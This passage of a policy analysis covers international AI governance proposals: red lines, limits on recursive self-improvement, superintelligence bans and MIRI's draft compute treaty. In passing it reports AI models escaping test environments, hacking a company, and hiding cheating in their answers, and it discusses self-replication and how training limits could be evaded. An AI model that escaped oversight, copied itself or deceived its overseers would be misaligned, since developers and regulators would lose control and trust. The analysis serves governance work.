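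They differ more over the passage on why society may need to buy time. Soares thinks an ordinary reader will take "address emerging risks" to refer to models that break out of a test environment and hack a company, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. He also sees little use in the signatories' "security measures" and "oversight", because neither would restrain a superintelligence once recursive self-improvement was under way. In his version, society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

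Mowshowitz prefers that version too, but says the statement would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". He calls the phrase about emerging risks "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends the choice because people can agree to prepare without agreeing on what they fear. He thinks security and oversight are necessary even if they are insufficient, and that advocates can argue later about what else is needed. Soares reads the reference to existing work on model releases as a pretence that the situation is under control, but Mowshowitz defends it as a way to make the request attractive to the White House.

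The comments support Mowshowitz's claim about signatures. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy was proud to sign but is "not in favor of stopping", and people with views like Hadfield's or Sawyer's might also have objected to that word. A blunter text would probably have had fewer and less senior signatories, though it is impossible to know how many fewer.

Soares is right about the drawback, however. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians still suspect AI's capabilities might be marketing, while the debate inside the companies is whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. Politicians could not learn that from the statement, and the ambiguity that helped it collect signatures has also made it easier for some of them to read their own priorities into it. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible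 AI Innovation* (2026), the US congressman Josh Gottheimer took the statement as support for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", especially in national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. Another congressman, Ted Lieu, linked it to a bill for an AI kill switch, according to The Next Web. Both ideas may have merit, but neither is an international effort to build tools for pacing.

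### What a government would have to do

The request names no responsible body, budget, threshold or date. A government could meet it with a small research grant and a working group, or with a verification programme lasting many years. Without a deadline, nobody can show that a government has failed to meet it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, by contrast, asks for an agreement by the end of 2026, so anyone can check whether states have reached one.

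Mowshowitz thinks that adding such details would have been a serious mistake, because each one would have given somebody a reason not to sign. That is a fair defence of a petition, but omitting the details leaves the hardest choices to whoever turns the request into policy. IFP's report is much more detailed. It proposes 23 measures, including a consortium with industry to build verification technology and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. It also recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and gain time. Chinese officials could easily see those controls as part of the race that the signatories want to be able to slow. Even this report leaves the thresholds for pacing to later analysis.

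Some critics think the employees addressed the wrong people. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web. This objection is weak because rivals might carry on, but a reader of Mowshowitz's blog made a better version of it. Employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, the reader argued, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. Physicists who built nuclear weapons and later petitioned against them had much less influence on government policy. The signatories do have more power over their employers than over Washington, and Schulman's suggestion of voluntary mechanisms would use that power, but in the request they ask nothing of the companies.

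The two nonprofits that helped organise the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, do not appear to have followed it with their own pacing programme, though both have relevant experience. Guidelight works on standards and assessments for safe AI development, according to a staff member's MATS profile, *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*. Encode AI works on legislation, and takes credit for a provision in the US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year that requires a positive human action by the President to launch a nuclear weapon. It also says it secured language in a Senate defence spending bill directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritise work on hardware security and on understanding how AI systems reach their outputs.

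## Red lines that no AI may cross

Campaigners for red lines start with specific dangers, whereas the employees asked for the means to pace AI development without specifying what those means should prevent. The campaigners want states to agree on things that no AI may do, and that nobody may do with AI, at any pace of development. A state could accept some of these bans without slowing development at all, which makes red lines look like the easiest kind of international limit to agree on.

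### Limits on people and limits on systems

A red line is a specific use or behaviour of AI that states agree must never occur. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by advocates on the OECD's AI policy site, shows how the same concern can lead to a limit on use or on behaviour. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance applies to the police force or company that would deploy the system, even though the system itself may be capable of surveillance. If the limit is on behaviour, the developer must build a system that refuses to track people, even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it into doing so.

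States have to watch different actors to enforce different red lines. Only a government can give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so a ban on doing so is a promise between governments. But an AI may copy itself to other computers against the wishes of everyone involved, including its developer, and a law against ordering it to do so would not cover that case.

Many of the proposed limits on behaviour are limits on ability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes, as one example, a ban on developing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. This is much stricter than a ban on the act, because it also covers systems that have the ability but never use it. It is easier to check, since a laboratory can test in a closed environment whether a model can copy itself but cannot monitor every copy of the model indefinitely.

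### Clear, verifiable and acceptable to rivals

A workable red line has to be clear enough to test, verifiable by outsiders, and acceptable to governments that distrust each other. The post on the OECD's site suggests making a line clear by choosing one case that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This method suits self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, but is much harder to apply to "power-seeking". An agent that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless task has increased its power, and so has one that installs a useful program, though only slightly.

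The World Economic Forum (2025) found similar problems with more familiar dangers. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effect depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. A ban on discrimination is difficult because countries disagree about which groups the law protects.

A red line can also meet one criterion and fail another. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system. A red line against self-replication would be much easier to check, because inspectors with access to a model could test for it, but the two governments have not agreed on one.

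According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that states begin with narrow agreements all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced such weapons, so they would give up little by agreeing to this ban. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, warns that verification cannot remove all the politics from technology, and states will argue about where to draw the red lines, among other things.

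### Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists

Much of the idea comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed on five lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

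- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

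Tests for the other red lines depend on the one against deception, because a model that can hide an ability may pass any test for it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, Bengio said that AI agents had already altered their answers to hide cheating.

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and a country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), senior Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day were enthusiastic, which is encouraging but does not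 commit their government to anything.

Later meetings developed the plan. The Venice statement of September 2024, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed that developers prove their compliance to their own national authorities. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records that the scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on deception and called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

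The latest statement dates from the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. The English text, which Tsinghua AIR (2026) published in full, does not contain the term "red line". The scientists recommend that states recognise a common threat from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. They expect such actors to gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year, even with minimal resources. They propose that governments and developers set cyber capability thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and a delay in wider release, and write these thresholds into a "legal compact". The delays need not be permanent.

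This is easier for rivals to accept, since the United States and China both have reason to fear terrorists with powerful tools. But a threshold that delays a release is a much weaker limit than a ban. The London text also mentions loss of control over AI only as a future risk.

AI has arguably already crossed the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can both build sophisticated attacks by themselves, even though Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the statement. Whether either model crosses the line depends on what losses count as serious and whether success in a simulated attack is enough evidence, and no institution has the authority to decide.

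### The Global Call and its deadline

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) lists more than 200 individual signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations at launch. More than 300 individuals and 90 organisations have now signed. Signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

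As with the employees' statement, some signatories had reservations. Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the warning that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, but that he signed because he thought the world had done too little about the risks.

The organisers endorse no particular red line and want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. They offer ten examples.

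| Example of a red line | Limit on | Earlier support that the organisers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions | Use | US and Chinese leaders, 2024 |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | None |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | UNESCO recommendation, 193 states |
| AI that poses as a human without disclosure | Use | None |
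| Child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors | Use | None |
| Mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | Use | None |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | None |
| Systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | Behaviour | Chinese and Western scientists |
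| Systems that humans cannot shut down at once if they lose control | Behaviour | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

States have given hardly any support to limits on what AI systems themselves do, apart from weapons treaties that predate modern AI. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. But The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the Act's bans all concern how people apply AI, not what a system may be capable of.

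The organisers proposed several routes to an agreement. Willing countries would raise the subject in the G7, G20 and BRICS groups, and the UN's scientific panel would identify lines that are technically clear and verifiable. States could endorse a first set at the India summit in February 2026, then consult more widely through the UN's Global Dialogue in July. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. The treaty would list prohibitions, provide a way to verify compliance and create an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations.

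This plan could not have met the Call's own deadline. The signatories urge governments to reach an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but even if every step of the plan had succeeded, states would only have begun to negotiate by then.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that no such agreement existed, and none appears to have followed by early December. The nearest result is a declaration that AI should remain under human control, which more than 27 heads of state and government had signed, according to AI Safety Connect. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two countries also began a dialogue on AI in September. The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months, and its organisers say the same six areas of risk came up independently at each. That is weak evidence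 of agreement between states, because people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already.

Many governments have other priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most other groups put safety first. The US government also rejected "centralized global governance" of AI in 2025. However, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the campaign's two lead organisers, notes that President Trump promised an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

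The organisers cite earlier treaties as proof that rivals can agree. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is an impressive precedent for verification, but inspectors have no way to measure a model's ability to improve itself that is comparable to weighing a chemical stockpile. The organisers also point to the Mine Ban Treaty, which middle-sized states and civil society achieved without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on AI would leave out the countries where the most capable systems are made.

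### Where a line on self-improvement could lie

On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which holds events on AI safety at the UN, published a narrower proposal, the *Statement on RSI 2026*. It urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely", arguing that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that AI that improves itself would widen the gap. Twenty-two organisations and nine individuals had signed by 28 September.

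The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. An independent authority would enforce safety requirements, even for models that a company uses only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis. The limit on self-improvement is closer to a moratorium than to a red line because it would end once self-improvement became safe. The statement includes no test for deciding when that has happened.

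It also sets no threshold for how much an AI may contribute to its successor. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a ban on any contribution would outlaw the way the company works today. The Beijing wording may be too permissive. It allows self-improvement with "explicit human approval and assistance", and an engineer might meet that condition by approving a month of automated experiments at once. Several thresholds are possible between these extremes.

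| Possible line | Evidence of a crossing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes more than a set share of the code | Code records | Counts quantity, and AI's share is already very high |
| AI starts a large training run without human approval | Run logs and approval records | People may approve what they do not understand |
| AI chooses the research directions | Observers inside the company | Advice shades gradually into choice |
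| AI speeds up research by more than a set factor | Experiments and staff estimates | Nobody has a reliable measure |
| AI designs and trains its successor alone | No human work in the records | Comes too late to leave time for a response |

Human approval of large training runs is probably the best starting point, because it is clear and leaves a record. Approval would be more meaningful if people also had to take part in the research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for building AI that works with human researchers from the first idea to the experiment. They consider this safer and more achievable than self-improving AI. They propose it as a goal for the field, but a regulator could require it.

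Such a rule would be easiest for companies to follow now. In Anthropic's tests, its models rarely improved on a researcher's good choices, and while human judgement still adds that much, a company loses little by keeping people involved. As models improve, companies will lose more by following the rule and will have a stronger reason to evade it.

Outsiders could see very few of these crossings because the research takes place inside companies. Even OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests. Employees could report a violation only if they recognised it. Without access for auditors, companies would report their own compliance with a common threshold, as they already do with other figures.

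Work on such controls has barely begun. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology announced a project to design them, with a grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies how the two countries could verify shared commitments on AI safety more generally. There is some hope that China would take the subject seriously. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control, according to a newsletter's account of the event, *Special Edition*.

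### Getting a warning before the line

One objection to red lines is that a ban on an outcome gives no warning before it occurs. If the outcome is an AI escaping human control, the first proof of a violation may come too late for anyone to act on it. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in September 2026 that AI which "escapes its testing environment" is too powerful. By that standard, OpenAI's models had already crossed the line two months earlier.

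Advocates reply that red lines are meant to prevent violations, because developers would have to prove beforehand that their systems will not cross them. The operator of a nuclear plant must likewise show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor. Segerie says that states should also ban the precursors of the worst outcomes, and that this is why the campaign's examples include self-improvement, a line that AI would cross before reaching superintelligence.

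The demand for proof answers the objection but has a serious drawback. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" could not provide such proof. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would have to stop companies from deploying models that people already use. Red lines would then be much stricter than the "lowest common denominator" that the Global Call's organisers say states can agree on.

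A milder remedy is to set a warning threshold below the red line and require developers who reach it to stop and submit to tests. Incident reports could help determine where to set this threshold. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which draws on discussions among 76 experts from 16 countries, recommends using such reports to identify, refine and enforce red lines.

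The faster AI progresses, the further below the red line the warning threshold must be. If a dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, and regulators need *r* months to detect it, confirm it and act, the ability grows by a factor of 2<sup>*r*/*d*</sup> in that time. The threshold must be lower than the red line by at least that factor. If the ability doubles every four months and a response takes eight, the threshold can be at most a quarter of the forbidden level. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the threshold can be at most 1/256 of that level, which today's models might already exceed. Warning thresholds for every other danger therefore work only if self-improvement is limited first or regulators can respond much faster.

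## Bans, moratoriums and a full draft treaty

A red line lets developers keep advancing until they get close to it, so regulators have to recognise every danger in time. Supporters of bans and moratoriums want to halt the most dangerous development so that nobody has to predict which ability will appear next. They agree less on what should stop and what would allow it to start again.

### What ends the halt

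A moratorium halts an activity until a set date or until a stated condition is met, while a prohibition lasts unless those who made it lift it. The difference matters most when states can't agree on what to do next. If a six-month moratorium expired during the deadlock, companies could resume work, whereas under a prohibition they would first have to persuade states to lift it. If a moratorium depends on a condition, someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and they can make the halt permanent by never accepting that it has.

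The October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Under this wording, governments could keep the ban even if both conditions were met, so the statement does ask for a prohibition, although Fortune (2025) and the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, both called it a moratorium.

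A prohibition can also be unconditional. In September 2026, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress could still repeal such a law, but it would have no set criteria for what evidence would justify doing so.

### Four public calls

FLI's statement drew an unusual mix of signatories, including five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after publication, and the total has since passed 130,000.

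To accompany the statement, the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it once developers could show it was safe. The split affects FLI's second condition, strong public support, for which the statement sets no threshold. If the 30% never changed their minds, at most 70% of Americans could support building superintelligence.

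Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), concluded from the poll that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who did not choose the present course may have been unsure. The survey is also weaker evidence than an independent one would be, since FLI was campaigning for the policy it asked about. Respondents who opposed the present course did not necessarily think a ban would work, as FLI's fuller analysis reports that a majority expected developers to build superhuman AI anyway.

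ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, lobbies legislators directly for a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026 it published a letter from more than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill against building superintelligence in the UK and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Miotti says ControlAI's wider coalition has more than 150 lawmakers in the UK and Canada who want binding limits "up to a ban", so some may want less than a ban.

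In the essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026), Miotti proposes that the United States first ban superintelligence at home, then join other countries in a "trust but verify" agreement. Members would stop anyone from building it on their territory and deter outsiders through export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti thinks they could enforce this because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and because large data centres are visible from space. But within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips might let developers build superintelligence with resources too small to monitor.

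Some people doubt that rivals will cooperate. Miotti replies that people once doubted nuclear nonproliferation too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. The world survived because a country can own a nuclear weapon without using it, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would be a catastrophe as soon as someone built it. A ban with nonproliferation's record would therefore have failed four times. Miotti's earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed compute threshold, but the essay doesn't specify a threshold.

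Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the broadest call, which more than 60 civil society organisations and experts issued on 29 September 2026. The signatories want governments to immediately halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and to start negotiating a binding agreement. They also want companies to stop deploying frontier models, and investors to pause funding and disclose how much they have at stake.

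The signatories argue largely from human rights. Their work includes labour rights, racial and gender justice, education and civil liberties, and they object to harms that AI already causes: mass fraud, surveillance, faster weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth and power. They mention experts' warnings of an existential threat, but much of their argument doesn't depend on those warnings. They also object that a few private companies decide how much danger the public must accept, and that these companies face far weaker rules than makers of medicines or aircraft.

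The moratorium would end when five conditions held:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release.
- Companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have a legal duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm, and executives face civil and criminal liability.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
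- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Most of these conditions are laws that parliaments could pass, so the halt could end before anyone had solved alignment. The fourth condition largely addresses this by replacing the moratorium with a prohibition on uncontrollable systems. The definition of frontier AI is a bigger problem because it covers models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm" and sets no threshold. Companies would have to stop selling these models immediately, so a strict regulator could take products off the market that millions of people use today, whereas FLI's statement would not affect them.

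### From a demand to treaty text

None of these calls contains a test that an inspector could apply. The main contribution of MIRI's draft agreement is to supply one. In the version they presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Scher and colleagues say it shows what FLI's prohibition could look like in practice. Most of its fifteen articles have notes on their purpose and on precedents in earlier treaties. Its numbers are the drafters' best guesses.

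The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

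The preamble may reduce support for the draft. Signatories would declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Scher and colleagues hope to attract governments that worry more about unemployment or instability than about misaligned AI, but these governments might refuse to endorse that statement.

### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

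| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with advance approval, under monitoring and with approved techniques only |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to submit its training code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above the ban's compute threshold, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

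The upper limit is low enough that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took three times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expect models trained with current algorithms to be harmless, leaving some margin for better algorithms. They note that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

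People could, however, keep using existing AI models, partly because no government can recall open weights. The lower limit on further training is meant to prevent anyone from making these models much stronger.

That limit applies to each run, and the definitions do not settle whether repeated runs on one model count together. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. Someone who trained the same model for a week at a time, staying just under the monitored level, could reach about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year, five times the limit on further training, without telling anyone. The treaty could close this gap in the text by counting all the training a model receives, but inspectors would still have trouble noticing such a small operation.

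### Registering and gathering chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if a state does not know who has the chips to exceed it. The draft therefore covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which is more than most individuals own. The cut-off follows from the training limits. Used efficiently at low numerical precision, an H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate they reach the monitored level in 7.3 days and the prohibited level in two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in less than three hours.

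Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find all such clusters on its territory, place them in declared facilities and submit a register of every chip's type, location and, where available, serial number. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

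Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. A large data centre could stay where it was if the state could secure and monitor it. New chips would be tracked from the factory onwards, and the governing council could cap yearly production to stop states from stockpiling them. Inspectors would check that owners used the chips only for permitted work, such as running existing models.

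The schedule is inconsistent. The treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but an appendix starts with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and allows two years for those of 16 to 100. The longer period is more realistic because small clusters are hard to detect. But 100 chips can complete a prohibited run in 117 days, so an undiscovered cluster of that size could complete six in two years. So many models had already passed the limit by 2025 that a few more would probably not be disastrous, but they would still show other states that the limit was being evaded.

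Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI industry, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided that the benefits of existing AI justified keeping the chips despite the shorter warning, as long as inspectors could verify how owners used them.

### Limits on research

The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons to make an exception. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about 7.2. Finally, a method other than today's deep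 learning might need far fewer chips.

The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- Training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it requires.
- Ways to train AI across scattered sites or otherwise evade the limits.
- Advances in making AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

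Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They also suggest paying people to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

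### A paper on more efficient training

A hard case for these limits would be a paper in which a university group shows that its new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, halves the compute needed to train a language model.

The paper is restricted only if halving the compute required counts as a dramatic reduction, and the draft sets no numerical threshold. At the historical rate of improvement, a halving represents seven or eight months of progress, so the research division might well decide that it does. Few people would call a 10% reduction dramatic, but ten in a row would cut the compute required by 65%, almost a year's progress. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is much broader than the article. The division would have to choose between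 letting small gains accumulate and banning a large part of ordinary machine-learning research.

The group's work could be restricted even if they intended the optimiser for medical scans. Research on medical diagnosis is unrestricted only if it does not advance general abilities, and an optimiser that speeds up training on scans may also speed up the training of a language model.

If the division classified the work as controlled, the group could continue and share its results with the regulators. If the division prohibited the work, the group could not publish it or teach it to students. If the group had made the discovery by accident, it would report it through a secure national channel. In the United States, the group could challenge the ban in court. In the closest precedent, the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, but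 dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

If the paper is already online, the draft treaty still restricts what companies can do with it. Training runs in the monitored range may use only methods on an approved list, so a company could not openly use the optimiser there. But it could still run the optimiser on a small, unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s would then need one year instead of two to match a model trained at the prohibited level, and after an advance as large as the transformer they would need only about 100 days. The technical body's director could lower the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, and the governing council would decide whether to keep the change.

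The rules would therefore work best against a large discovery that regulators heard about before publication, and much less well against a steady flow of small ones. A numerical standard, such as a ban on any method that cuts compute by more than a tenth, would be clearer. But a saving on a small model may disappear on a large one, and to check, regulators might have to carry out the kind of run that the treaty bans.

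### Who would govern the agreement

The agreement would have two main bodies. An Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and pay the costs. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and maintain the detailed rules under a director whom the council appoints for four years. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

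Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could respond quickly, though it could admit more members. Other states could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. Amendments it adopted would take effect without anyone else voting, so a country such as France or India would accept limits on its industry that the United States and China could change without its consent.

The consensus rule also weakens challenge inspections, the most important kind. A state that suspected a secret project could request one, and a team would have to be let in at short notice, but only if the whole council approved. On a council of just China and the United States, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would also use its own intelligence services and receive all the technical body's data, so a refusal would look suspicious, but that is much less useful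 than an inspection. It would be better to bar members from voting on inspections of their own territory.

Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty that China leads. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan accepts them through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

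### States that stay out

Under the draft, only members may own AI chips that, unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. Members would normally not sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-members, and would need permission to sell non-members many other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could stop that too. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join, both to gain access to a valuable technology and because of American and Chinese pressure.

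If a member or an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, states would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. They would have to limit harm to civilians, publish their aims and stop once the threat was gone, and they could not use an attack to seize territory or change a government. A state could act alone on credible evidence, because the council would review the action only afterwards.

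Scher and colleagues argue that writing this down would deter violations and restrain those who respond to them. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way. The legal basis is doubtful because they rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but non-members would not be bound by that promise. If a non-member had nuclear weapons, a strike meant to prevent a catastrophe could provoke nuclear retaliation.

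*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because it would kill them too. It says a reckless leader might try if there were a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but that these are not the true odds.

This reply is hard to combine with MIRI's appeal to governments, which assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop. Suppose a leader believes that building superintelligence has a probability *p* of causing extinction, a loss of *L*, and will otherwise bring a gain of *G*. Building looks attractive if (1 − *p*)*G* exceeds *pL*. At *p* = 0.1, the leader holds back only if *L* is more than nine times *G*. Most leaders presumably value their country's survival far above that threshold, but one who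 faced military defeat or overthrow might not. The risk that persuades a cautious government to join may therefore be too small to restrain a desperate one, which is why the draft needs its threat of force.

### The staged route

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to adopt the whole agreement at once. They sketch six stages as one possible path, without recommending it.

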